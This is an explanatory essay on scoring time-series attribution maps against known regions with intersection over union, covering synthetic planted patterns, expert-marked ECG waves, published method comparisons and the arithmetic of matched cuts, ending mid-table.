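# Scoring time-series explanations against known regions with intersection over union

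## Attribution maps and the idea of a known answer

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as the voltage trace of a heart or the readings of a motion sensor. A time-series classifier, often a neural network, assigns each sequence to one of a fixed set of classes. An attribution map explains one of these decisions by giving every time step a number for its importance to the prediction. Many methods can compute such maps, and their maps can disagree about the same prediction. One way to test them is to use data in which the evidence for the class lies in a known stretch of the series, and to measure how much the time steps with the highest values in the map overlap that stretch. A simple measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of time steps in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them.

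### What goes into a classifier and what comes out

*Explainable AI for Time Series Classification* (Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues, 2022) calls a series univariate when each time step holds a single number and multivariate when it holds several. Each sequence in a multivariate series is a channel. In both cases the classifier learns from labelled examples, returns a probability for each class, and predicts the most probable class.

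A single-lead electrocardiogram (ECG) is a univariate time series. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram*, Suh, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained a network on ECG strips of 2,049 voltage readings, or about eight seconds of recording. Each strip contains several heartbeats, and the network assigns it to one of three classes: all beats normal, at least one premature beat from the upper chambers of the heart, or at least one from the lower chambers. The network learns only from the label of the whole strip, but the dataset has a label for every beat, so the location of the abnormal beat in any abnormal strip is known.

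*The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018* (2018) provides a multivariate example, BasicMotions. Four students wore a smartwatch while standing, walking, running and playing badminton. The watch recorded acceleration and rotation along three axes each, ten times a second for ten seconds. The classifier's input is therefore a grid of 100 steps by 6 channels, and its output is four class probabilities. Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues (2026), who have since enlarged the archive from 30 problems to 133, stress in *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* that neighbouring values in a series depend on one another, unlike the columns of an ordinary table. A badminton stroke, for example, spans many readings and could not be identified from any single one.

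An attribution map has the same layout as the input. The map for the ECG strip has 2,049 numbers. The map for BasicMotions has 600, one for each channel at each step, or 100 if the method scores whole steps. Each map explains one prediction by one model. A second network with the same accuracy may well produce a different map for the same strip, and both maps may be right.

### Families of attribution methods

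Attribution maps based on gradients take the least computation. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) takes the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel of an image and uses its size as the pixel's importance, which requires a single backward pass through the network. The same calculation works on time steps. But it measures only the slope at the input, so if the score has already levelled off there, the gradient is zero however much the input contributed.

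Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient gives x no credit at all. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline input x′ (all zeros, for instance), moves in a straight line to the real input x, and accumulates the gradients of the model output F along the way:

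IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the flat function, with a baseline of 0, this gives x an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in output. In general, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). Several sets of axioms lead to this formula, but according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), each set fixes the path in advance.

Occlusion measures importance without using derivatives. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply. On a time series, occlusion replaces a window of steps with zeros or another neutral value and takes the drop in the class score as that window's importance.

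Shapley-value methods come from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a payoff fairly among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a version in which the players are parts of the input and the payoff is the model's output. A player's attribution is the average change in output when it joins, taken over all the orders in which the players could join. For time series, somebody has to decide what counts as a player. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) lists earlier methods that use single cells, single time steps or fixed windows, and proposes groups of related channels over a segment of time. The choice affects how much computation is needed, since a hundred single steps form 2¹⁰⁰ possible coalitions, so the method has to sample them, while ten windows of ten steps form 1,024.

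Some methods explain a prediction by using optimisation to learn a mask over the input. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) introduces Dynamask, which fits a grid of numbers between 0 and 1 to a single input. A value near 1 leaves the measurement nearly unchanged, and a value near 0 replaces it with something like an average of its neighbours in time. The optimisation keeps the prediction close to the original while pushing the mask to retain only a chosen fraction of the input. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (Enguehard, 2023) describes this as a preservation game and contrasts it with a deletion game, which masks as little as possible while lowering the prediction as much as possible. The two games can give different answers for the same model. If a series contains the class pattern twice, preserving one copy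 may be enough to keep the prediction, but destroying the prediction may require masking both.

### Faithfulness, localization and plausibility

We will use a small example throughout. A series with one channel has T = 100 steps. The pattern that defines its class occupies steps 41 to 60, and the rest is noise. The known region has m = 20 steps, and its prevalence, the share of the series it occupies, is m/T = 0.2. Suppose that a classifier gets the class right and that an attribution map has its highest values at steps 41 to 60. Calling this map good could mean three different things.

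Faithfulness, sometimes called correctness or fidelity, is how accurately the map reflects what the model used for its prediction. Localization is how well the map agrees with the known region. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses "plausibility" to mean how convincing the explanation is to people.

Faithfulness and localization can conflict. Suppose that the recording device adds a slight offset to the first twenty steps of every series in this class, and that the classifier relies on the offset and ignores the pattern at steps 41 to 60. A map that highlights steps 1 to 20 is then faithful but has no localization, while a map that highlights steps 41 to 60 has perfect localization but misrepresents the model. This can happen even when the explanation is built into the model. In *AnchorMoE*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a classifier whose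 class scores are exact sums of contributions from segments of the series, so the explanation is part of the computation. They acknowledge that such a model can still rely on background noise, which its explanation will then accurately show.

Plausibility is an even looser standard. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a text model's outputs by highlighting random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who use the system make better decisions because the odd-looking punctuation highlights warn them of errors, but the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its output.

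Time-series explanations are also harder to check because few people can read the data. Anyone can see whether an attribution map for a picture of a rooster highlights the comb, as Theissler and colleagues remark, but a stretch of sensor readings means little without expert knowledge. Experts also bring their own expectations. Theissler and colleagues recount a study in which two doctors dismissed the highlighted parts of ECG recordings as medically meaningless because the highlights did not cover entire intervals. That is a reasonable complaint from someone who has to use the explanation, but the doctors could not know whether the network had used those points.

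### Why a known region seems to help

Of the three properties, faithfulness is usually the one people want from an attribution map, and it is by far the hardest to measure. Inspecting every weight of a neural network does not show which time steps mattered. Researchers therefore use proxies, which, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. Human judgment does not solve the problem either because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation would not need it.

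The most common proxy is the perturbation test, which alters the points that the map ranks as important and measures the change in the model's output. But an altered series may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated the effects of altering the data from faults in the model or the attribution method, so they argued from axioms instead.

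Ordinary datasets are of little use here because they seldom mark which part of a series contains the evidence for its class. In BasicMotions, for example, the label "badminton" applies to the whole ten-second recording.

A researcher can instead generate the 100-step series, with the class pattern at steps 41 to 60 and the same kind of noise everywhere else in both classes. A classifier that tells the classes apart with high accuracy has presumably learned the pattern, since nothing else in the data distinguishes them. A faithful map should then have its highest values in the known region. Comparing the map with that region requires no human judge or altered inputs, and it gives a single number that anyone can compute for any method.

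Most of this argument is sound, but its weak step is the assumption that the classifier uses the planted region. Baer (2026) states this assumption in *xaitimesynth*, a software package that generates such series and records the location of the pattern, and explains how it can fail. The generating process may leave unintended differences between the classes, such as in overall signal statistics, and the model may use those as a shortcut. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, attribute the difficulty to the phrase "ground truth", which can refer to the features that determine the label when the data are generated or to the features that influence a particular model's output. A planted region is ground truth in the first sense, so any conclusion about faithfulness still depends on the assumption that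 the trained classifier uses that region.

The premise is less secure for real recordings. In the ECG case the known region is the abnormal beat, but a beat is premature only relative to the one before it, so some of the evidence may well lie outside the marked points. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) also give some reason for caution. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, they scored the same maps against planted regions and with perturbation tests. They expected the two methods to agree but found only weak correlations.

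### Where intersection over union comes from

Intersection over union dates from 1901, when the Swiss botanist Paul Jaccard compared the plant life of Alpine districts by dividing the number of species two districts shared by the number found in at least one of them. Computer vision researchers later used the same ratio to grade object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find. They divided the area where the detector's box overlapped a human annotator's box by the total area the two boxes covered. In the PASCAL Visual Object Classes challenge, a yearly competition that started in 2005, a detection counted as correct if this ratio exceeded one half.

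Attribution maps for images, called saliency maps in that field, were also scored this way in a similar contest, the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the largest gradients to lie on the object. For each image, they used the most salient 5 per cent of pixels as a starting point for separating the object from its background, then drew a box around the result and submitted it. Their error was 46.4 per cent, compared with the winner's 29.9 per cent, a respectable result for a network trained only on image labels.

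In that contest, the map was a tool for finding objects. Later evaluations instead used the object's known location to test the attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues had a sensible objection to this. When they applied integrated gradients to a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, some of the attribution fell on the leaf, which may have contributed to the prediction. A score based on a box around the butterfly would count that attribution as an error.

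Suh and colleagues applied the procedure to ECG strips. If the abnormal beats in a strip cover n points, they select the n points with the highest attribution and compute the IoU between the selected points and the abnormal ones. For the 100-step series, this means comparing steps 41 to 60 with the 20 steps that have the highest attribution. Kim and Park also use IoU to measure how well their method recovers patterns planted in synthetic multivariate series.

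## How the known regions are made

A researcher can get known regions by generating artificial series and planting the class pattern at a position the program records, or by using real recordings on which an expert has marked the stretch that matters.

### Planting a pattern in noise

The usual way to plant a pattern is to add a feature f to a background n, which gives the series x = n + f. The background is a full-length series that carries no information about the class, such as random noise. The feature has the same length but is zero everywhere except in a short window, which holds the pattern of one class.

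1. Draw 100 values of noise. This is n.
2. Choose a class and a window of 20 steps, say 41 to 60. Write the pattern of that class into those steps of f and leave the other 80 at zero.
3. Add n and f to get the series x.
4. Store a binary mask, a list of 100 entries with a 1 at steps 41 to 60 and a 0 elsewhere. This is the known region.
5. Repeat with fresh noise and a new window position for every series, until there are enough for a training set and a test set.
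6. Train the classifier on the series and their class labels, without the masks.
7. Compute an attribution map for each test series and compare it with that series' mask.

If the pattern always sat at time steps 41 to 60, a map that highlighted those steps for every input would get a perfect score without depending on the model or the series. The new random position in step 5 removes most of this advantage. A map that always highlights the middle 20 time steps still overlaps the pattern by 4.9 steps on average, compared with 4.0 for 20 steps picked at random, because a 20-step window can start at 81 positions, of which 20 cover time step 50 and only one covers time step 1.

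Baer wrote the xaitimesynth package because researchers had been programming this recipe from scratch for each study. Its backgrounds include Gaussian noise, uniform noise, red noise (in which neighbouring values resemble each other), random walks, seasonal cycles and trends. Its features include peaks, troughs and smooth bumps called Gaussian pulses. Any of these can serve as background or feature, so the planted pattern can be a short burst of a seasonal cycle. Users can also supply their own functions. In a multivariate series, each channel can have its own background and feature, and the user decides whether the windows line up across channels.

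The worked example in Baer's paper has two classes of 100-step series, both with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. One class contains a pulse of height 3. The other contains an oscillation of amplitude 3 that repeats every ten steps. Each pattern fills 30 steps at a random position, so m = 30 and the prevalence is 0.3. The program generates 200 series for training and another 50, from a different random seed, for testing. Including a pattern in both classes helps because series of plain noise would have no known region to score their maps against.

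The example also suggests how easily class information can leak out of the window. Its last step standardises the data to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If each series is standardised separately, this shifts the background as well as the pattern. A pulse is positive throughout, so it raises the mean of its series, and subtracting that mean pushes the other 70 steps down. An oscillation that completes three full cycles adds nothing to the mean, so the background in the other class stays near zero. For a pulse of height 3 whose own standard deviation is 5 steps, the shift is about 0.38 before rescaling. Noise would hide this shift at any single step, but a network that averages over 70 steps could detect it easily. The mask would still mark only the window as evidence. Baer warns about this kind of shortcut. A researcher can look for it by training a second classifier on the background steps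 alone, which should do no better than guessing if nothing has leaked.

### Adding things that the mask leaves out

A pattern planted in plain noise is easy to find, so some researchers add competing material. Xie and colleagues built four such datasets to test AnchorMoE. Every series has 128 steps and four channels and belongs to one of three classes. The background is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.18. Each planted pattern, or motif, lasts 16 steps and is a sine, square or triangular wave, a Gaussian bump or a high-frequency sine. The class determines which channels receive the motifs. Xie and colleagues train on 900 series and evaluate on 300. They score explanation maps only for correct predictions, up to 120 per run, and average the scores over three random seeds.

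In the Localized-Context dataset, each series has one motif, so the mask covers 16 of 128 steps, a prevalence of 0.125. A weak offset whose value depends on the class also runs along the entire last channel, but the mask excludes it. Composition-Context has the same unmasked offset and two motifs, one in each half of the series, which jointly determine the class. The Distractor dataset combines two motifs with one strong pattern unrelated to the label, and Multi-Distractor has three such patterns. The mask excludes these patterns too.

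Leaving out the distractors is easy to defend because they carry no class information, so high attribution there means that either the classifier or the attribution method has gone wrong. I think leaving out the offset is harder to defend, because the offset is evidence of the class.

Xie and colleagues left the offset unmarked to test whether a method picks out the compact motif or spreads importance over weak context. But the offset is easier to detect over a whole channel than at any single step. The average of 128 noise values with a standard deviation of 0.18 has a standard error of 0.016, so an offset of 0.05 would shift the average by about three standard errors. A classifier could reasonably rely on the offset, and a map that correctly showed this reliance would score lower.

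Kim and Park plant their patterns in blocks. They divide each series' 12 variables into four groups and its 100 time steps into five segments, making 20 blocks. In the Single setting, one block determines the target, and in the Two setting, two blocks determine it jointly. The Distractor setting adds patterns that are correlated with one another but irrelevant to the target. If the groups and segments are equal in size, each block covers 3 variables and 20 steps, or 60 of the 1,200 cells, so the prevalence in the Single setting is 0.05.

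Kim and Park's explanation method works with the same kind of block and gives every cell in a block the same attribution. When it finds the right block, its map matches the mask's shape exactly. A method that scores whole time steps cannot do this, because it has to give all 12 variables the same value even if only three matter. Kim and Park acknowledge that the construction may favour their method and advise against reading the results as an unbiased comparison. They also built a set in which the relevant group of variables changes partway through the series, which a single fixed grouping cannot represent perfectly. This set tests the method's assumptions more fairly, but its known regions are still made of blocks.

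### Waves and intervals marked on real ECGs

Most known regions on real time series come from electrocardiograms, because cardiologists have names for the parts of a heartbeat and rules for reading them. A normal beat starts with a small bump, the P wave, as the upper chambers of the heart activate. The QRS complex, a sharp spike with the R peak at its top, follows as the lower chambers activate. The T wave comes last, as the lower chambers recover. Doctors also measure stretches of the beat, such as the PR interval, from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, and the ST segment, between the QRS complex and the T wave.

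*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses three public databases (MIT-BIH, QT and LUDB) in which cardiologists marked the wave boundaries. Every beat has these boundaries, healthy or not, so making a known region also requires deciding which wave carries the evidence for a given diagnosis. For left-ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, Menadjiev and colleagues expect the evidence in the QRS complex, because cardiologists diagnose the condition chiefly from the QRS voltage. The region therefore combines one expert's marks on a particular recording with a general rule from cardiology.

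The hand-marked boundaries are fairly precise. *Deep learning based ECG segmentation for delineation of diverse arrhythmias* (2023) compares them on two leads, which record the same heartbeat simultaneously from different angles. The standard deviation of the difference between leads is 2.4 milliseconds for the start of the QRS complex and 7.8 milliseconds for either end of the T wave. At 250 readings a second, 7.8 milliseconds is about two time steps.

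Such marks are scarce, however. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *IECG*, point out that large collections such as MIMIC-IV-ECG and PTB-XL have diagnoses for whole recordings but no marks showing where the evidence lies. One substitute is a second neural network that finds the waves. The one described in *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (2026) finds essentially every QRS complex (precision and recall of 1.000) but does slightly worse on P waves (recall of 0.978, precision of 0.937).

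Nguyen and colleagues generate the regions by rule. A network finds the waves, and a program flags anything outside clinical limits, such as a PR interval longer than 200 milliseconds. The program then keeps only the flags that match the diagnosis. In atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, the key sign is a missing P wave, so the program marks where the wave should have been. Nguyen and colleagues use these regions to train their model's attention. Scoring that attention against regions from the same rules would mostly measure how well the training had worked.

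A more direct approach is to ask experts what they looked at. In *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026), two experts diagnosed 20 PTB-XL recordings, half of them normal, without seeing the original labels. They named the segments that mattered, in windows of at least 25 milliseconds around the QRS complex and 50 milliseconds elsewhere, and the researchers converted these into binary masks. These regions are specific to each patient, but there are only 20 recordings and the windows are coarse. Experts also tend to mark wide regions. *Anomaly Detection in Electrocardiograms* (2024) reports that its method highlighted narrower stretches than the cardiologists had, because it responded to abrupt changes at individual points.

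### Abnormal beats and the 2022 comparison

Suh and colleagues used whole beats, so they did not have to decide which wave matters. Their data came from Icentia11K, a collection of single-lead recordings from 11,000 patients with labels for about two billion beats. They divided beats at the midpoint between neighbouring R peaks. Their 18-layer network classified about 90 per cent of the test strips correctly. They left out the normal strips, in which every beat would count as a target, and kept only abnormal strips that the network classified correctly with a probability above 90 per cent. This left an average of about 3,272 strips over five repetitions.

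Suh and colleagues compared eleven attribution methods on three measures. The first was IoU with a matched cut. The second, the pointing game, was the share of strips in which the highest point of the map fell inside an abnormal beat. The third, the degradation score, came from a perturbation test that flattened short windows from most to least important, then in the reverse order, and compared the two. The table gives a selection of the results.

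| Method | IoU | Pointing game | Degradation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.485 | 0.705 | 0.888 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.315 | 0.571 | 0.694 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.224 | 0.684 | 0.885 |
| Plain gradient | 0.190 | 0.365 | 0.346 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.116 | 0.398 | 0.237 |
| Random values | 0.109 | 0.186 | 0.004 |

Grad-CAM ranked first on all three measures. It takes the internal feature maps of a convolutional layer, weights them by the gradients of the class score, and stretches the result to the length of the input. Guided Grad-CAM combines that result with a full-resolution gradient map. KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values by sampling.

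Suh and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is the right choice for ECGs, but the size of its lead depends a lot on the measure. Integrated gradients nearly matched it on the pointing game and the degradation score, but had less than half its IoU. The shape of the known region probably explains much of this. At 75 beats a minute, a beat cut from midpoint to midpoint covers 200 points, of which a normal QRS complex takes up about 25. Grad-CAM produces broad, smooth humps that can fill a whole beat, while a method that puts its attribution on the QRS complex can find the right beat and still miss most of the region.

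### Later ECG studies

Later work gives more reason for caution in naming a best method. *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (2023) describes tests in which a network predicts a measurement instead of a diagnosis, so the task determines which part of the signal is relevant. For instance, a network that predicts the height of the P wave in one lead should depend strongly on that P wave. When the target was the length of an interval, all four methods tested, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, gave more attribution to the QRS complex than to the interval. The paper treats this as a reason to doubt the methods. That may be too harsh, since a network that measures a PR interval has to find the start of the QRS complex, where the interval ends.

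In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) derived ECG regions for four conditions from clinical guidelines and had cardiologists review them. The region was the PR interval for atrioventricular block (slow conduction between the upper and lower chambers), the ST segment for ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart muscle), and the QRS complex for left and right bundle branch block (delayed conduction within the lower chambers). They trained one network per condition on PTB-XL and applied 13 gradient-based methods to its correct positive predictions. They combined the resulting attribution maps over many heartbeats and measured what share of the positive attribution fell inside the region.

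Integrated gradients put 96.2 per cent of its attribution in the region for right bundle branch block, where random values put 31.9 per cent. For ischaemia it put 29.0 per cent in the region, below the 38.1 per cent for random values. The difference follows from the formula, which multiplies the accumulated gradient by the distance between the input and the baseline. With a baseline near zero, tall spikes can get a lot of attribution and a nearly flat ST segment gets little, whichever parts of the signal the network uses. Nine of the 13 methods fell below chance on at least one condition.

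The most striking contrast is between two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. In ischaemia, one version put 4.6 per cent of its attribution on the ST segment, while a variant that uses only the sign of the input, not its size, put 63.8 per cent there. Both versions explained the same predictions by the same network, so the gap must come from the methods. The higher figure is not necessarily more faithful, and Gumpfer and colleagues say that they measured agreement with the guidelines, not faithfulness. Their comparison does not include Grad-CAM, the 2022 winner, but it shows that a ranking from one kind of abnormality may not hold for another.

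### What each kind of region records

A planted region records exactly where a program added a pattern. Two researchers with the same code and random seed will get the same mask, and they can produce as many examples as they like. But the mask doesn't show how much of the pattern a classifier needs. A classifier may recognise a 16-step square wave from its first five steps, and when a pulse fades towards the ends of its window, some of the marked steps contain little but noise.

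An expert region marks the part of the signal a clinician reads, so it is more relevant to medicine but covers less of the evidence. Gumpfer and colleagues note that their masks contain the main diagnostic signs but not every relevant detail. The masks also apply to all leads, so attribution at the right time in an uninformative lead still counts as correct. Moving the mask boundaries by up to 10 time steps hardly changed their ranking of methods, but widening the masks by 20 steps included the neighbouring QRS complex and raised the scores of several poor methods above chance.

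A network may also find useful information that clinicians do not mark. When Menadjiev and colleagues gave a classifier the patient's age along with the ECG, age received more attribution than any part of the signal in 25 of 40 cases.

Planted patterns are simpler than much of the evidence in real recordings. The additive recipe adds a pattern to a window, and the values inside that window are enough to identify it. In a long PR interval, the evidence is the distance between two waves, each of which may look normal. In atrial fibrillation, the P wave is absent, so the most informative stretch of the recording may be nearly flat. An expert can draw a box around either of these, but an attribution map has only one number per time step, so it cannot show that two points are too far apart.

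## Computing the overlap score

To measure the overlap between an attribution map and a known region, a researcher has to turn the map's graded values into a set of highlighted time steps. This involves several choices, each of which can change the score even if the classifier and attribution method stay the same.

### Preparing the map

Researchers first choose which class output the map explains, usually that of the predicted class. Baer and colleagues do this for all 300 test series in each of their datasets, including misclassified ones. When the prediction is wrong, the map explains one class while the known region marks evidence for another, so a low overlap may result from the classifier's error. Most of their classifiers are right more than 90 per cent of the time, but one has an F1 score of only 0.7, so perhaps three in ten of its maps have this problem. Suh and colleagues avoid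 this by scoring only confident, correct predictions.

Some series belong to several classes at once. In *Evaluating the Temporal Detection Capability of Integrated Gradients Applied on Sound Classifier*, Dumpis and Virtanen (2026) trained a network to name household sounds, such as speech, a dog or a blender, in ten-second clips, using labels that gave no times. For every sound with a predicted probability above 0.5, they computed a separate map with integrated gradients and compared it with the times at which that sound occurs. The evaluation therefore excludes sounds that the network misses. Blenders have the second-highest average IoU, at 0.63, but the network detects only 15 per cent of them. Since there are only 97 test clips, the blender IoU probably averages just two or three clips.

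The overlap score can also depend on whether the map explains the probability of a class or the raw score from which the network computes that probability. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, explain the raw score. For example, a spike in the series might raise both raw scores of a two-class network equally. The spike would then get attribution in a map of either raw score but none in a map of the probability, because the probability depends only on the difference between the two raw scores.

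Computing the overlap also requires choosing how to treat the sign of each attribution. With integrated gradients, a positive value means that a step raised the class score relative to the baseline, and a negative value means that it lowered the score. Keeping only the positive values retains the evidence in favour of the class, while taking absolute values retains every step that affected the score in either direction.

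Absolute values suit plain gradients because a step with a negative gradient can still be important. Suppose the pattern at steps 41 to 60 is an oscillation, and the class score rises as the series matches it more closely. Raising a peak or lowering a trough then increases the score, so the gradient is positive at the peaks and negative at the troughs. With signed values, the troughs would fall to the bottom of the ranking and nearly half the known region would look unimportant. Integrated gradients has less of this problem because it multiplies the gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. If the baseline is zero, that difference is also negative at a trough, so the product is positive.

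Suh and colleagues tried both raw and absolute values for each method and reported whichever scored better. Raw values scored better for Grad-CAM, KernelSHAP and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one prediction), and absolute values scored better for everything else, including integrated gradients. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of reducing signed values in three colour channels to one positive number per pixel, and reported the best one for each method and measure. Reporting the best option treats the methods equally, but it shows each of them at its best. Someone explaining a prediction on ordinary data has no known region to tune against and must pick one option in advance.

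When a series has several channels, the order of adding attributions and taking absolute values matters. If two channels have attributions of 0.6 and −0.5 at the same time step, adding them first gives 0.1, while taking absolute values first gives 1.1. A researcher can avoid this choice by scoring each channel-and-time cell separately, if the known region also marks individual cells.

The map and the known region must then have the same resolution. Grad-CAM's map is shorter than the input, so researchers stretch it. Dumpis and Virtanen shorten their map, because their input has 320,000 samples and they want a score for each tenth of a second. They average the absolute attributions over windows of 3,200 samples, which leaves 100 frames. If they averaged signed values, the positive and negative attributions within each sound wave could largely cancel.

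Steps like these also smooth the map, which tends to increase its overlap with a continuous region by filling the gaps between isolated high values. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, deliberately blur their image maps before thresholding them. This is reasonable as long as every method gets the same blur, but the score then reflects both the attribution method and the blur.

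### Cutting the map and counting the overlap

Suppose that each of the 100 steps has one non-negative attribution value after preparation. The simplest method is to highlight the k steps with the highest values. A percentile threshold does the same thing, since keeping everything above the 80th percentile of 100 values means keeping the top 20. With a threshold on the values themselves, the number of highlighted steps depends on how the values are distributed. If a researcher rescales the map to run from 0 to 1 and highlights everything above 0.5, a map with one sharp spike may yield a single step and a flat map may yield 60.

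The number of highlighted steps affects the score a good deal, so *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) computes IoU at 19 thresholds between 0.05 and 0.95 and reports the area under the resulting curve. Suh and colleagues, Kim and colleagues and Xie and colleagues all use the matched cut instead, with k equal to the size of the known region, m. (Xie and colleagues count short patches of the series instead of single steps.)

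Let h be the number of steps that are both highlighted and in the known region. Then

IoU = h / (k + m − h)

Adding k and m counts the shared steps twice, so the denominator subtracts h once.

In the 100-step example, where m = 20, suppose the 20 highest attributions fall on steps 51 to 70. The highlighted set and the known region share steps 51 to 60, so h = 10. Together they cover steps 41 to 70, which is 20 + 20 − 10 = 30 steps. The IoU is 10/30, or 0.33. Precision, the share of highlighted steps that lie in the region, is 10/20, or 0.5. Recall, the share of the region that the map highlights, is also 0.5.

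The IoU depends only on the counts, so it would still be 0.33 if the ten wrong steps were scattered through the noise instead of next to the region.

When values are tied, the score can depend on how the program breaks the ties. Suppose a map has the same positive value at steps 46 to 50 and exactly zero everywhere else. A cut at k = 20 includes those 5 steps and 15 of the 95 steps tied at zero. If the program breaks ties at random, about 2.4 of those 15 steps will fall in the region on average, and the IoU will average 0.23. If it breaks ties by taking the earliest steps first, it adds steps 1 to 15, and the IoU is 5/35, or 0.14.

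If everything is shifted 40 steps earlier, the region is steps 1 to 20 and the map highlights steps 6 to 10. Taking the earliest zeros first then adds steps 1 to 5 and 11 to 20, which completes the region and gives an IoU of 1. Exact zeros are common. Setting a map's negative values to zero creates them, and Grad-CAM does this as its last step. Breaking ties at random, or averaging over many random orders, removes the dependence on position.

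If both sets are empty, the formula becomes 0/0. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* assigns this case a score of 1. That makes sense when an image has nothing to find and the map highlights nothing, but many such cases would inflate a dataset's average. The problem cannot arise with a matched cut and a non-empty known region.

### What the matched cut does to precision and recall

Precision is h/k and recall is h/m. The Dice coefficient, which machine-learning papers more often call the F1 score, is 2h/(k + m). When k = m, all three reduce to h/m. Call this common value p. The IoU becomes h/(2m − h), and dividing the top and bottom by m gives

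IoU = p / (2 − p)

| Region steps among the top 20 (h) | Precision, recall and Dice (p) | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 14 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 18 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the matched cut, IoU is always lower than the fraction of highlighted steps that are correct, except at 0 and 1, where the two are equal. This matters when people apply a fixed threshold. Kim and colleagues count an explanation as correct if its IoU is above 0.5, and they describe that standard as lenient. At the matched cut, it requires more than two thirds of the highlighted pixels to lie on the right object. In the 100-step example, 13 correct steps out of 20 would fail and 14 would pass.

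Since p/(2 − p) rises with p, IoU and precision rank maps for the same series in the same order. A map with more region steps in its top 20 scores higher on both. At the matched cut, precision, recall, Dice and IoU all give the same information about a single series, so reporting all four is redundant.

Average precision and average IoU can rank methods differently over several series, because IoU is not a linear function of precision. For example, one method might find 10 of the 20 region steps in each of two series, while another finds 19 in the first series and none in the second. The first method has the higher average precision, 0.5 against 0.475, but the second has the higher average IoU, 0.45 against 0.33. Raising precision from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.67 to the IoU, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0 subtracts only 0.33. Average IoU therefore favours methods that alternate between near-perfect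 and useless maps, which seems undesirable.

In practice the difference rarely matters. Xie and colleagues report average IoU and average precision at the matched cut for ten methods, including random values, on four synthetic datasets. Only one pair of methods changes order between the two measures. On Localized-Context, integrated gradients scores higher than DeepSHAP (a version of SHAP for neural networks) on IoU (0.188 to 0.186) and lower on precision (0.250 to 0.251). Both scores vary by about 0.1 between random seeds, so these gaps are too small to rank the two methods.

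For one series, precision is p = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). Because this relation is curved, applying it to an average IoU gives only an upper bound on the average precision. Grad-CAM had the highest average IoU on the ECG strips by a large margin, but its score of 0.485 implies an average precision of at most 0.65. On average, at least a third of the points it highlighted therefore lay outside the abnormal beats.

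Away from the matched cut, precision and recall separate, and IoU combines them:

1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1

Suppose the known region is 20 steps long. A map that highlights 40 steps, including the whole region, has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. A map that highlights only ten steps, all inside the region, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Both have an IoU of 0.5, so a paper that uses an unmatched cut, where the number of highlighted steps differs from the region's length, should report precision and recall separately. Dice adds no further information, because IoU = Dice / (2 − Dice) at any cut.

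### Other ways to score the same map

IoU at the matched cut does not depend on the order of the steps within the highlighted set or on anything about the steps outside it. Three maps of the 100-step series show what other measures detect.

Maps A and B contain the same values in different places. In each, ten steps have values of about 4, ten have about 2, ten have about 1, and the other 70 are close to zero, with tiny differences that determine the ranking. Map A has its 4s at steps 51 to 60, its 2s at steps 61 to 70 and its 1s at steps 41 to 50. Map B has its 4s at steps 61 to 70, its 2s at steps 51 to 60 and its 1s at steps 71 to 80, and its lowest values are at steps 41 to 50. Both maps have ten region steps in their top 20. Map C is the sparse map from the discussion of ties, with equal values at steps 46 to 50 and zeros elsewhere. Its scores on the ranking measures are averages over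 random orders of the tied steps.

| Measure | Map A | Map B | Map C |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU at the matched cut | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
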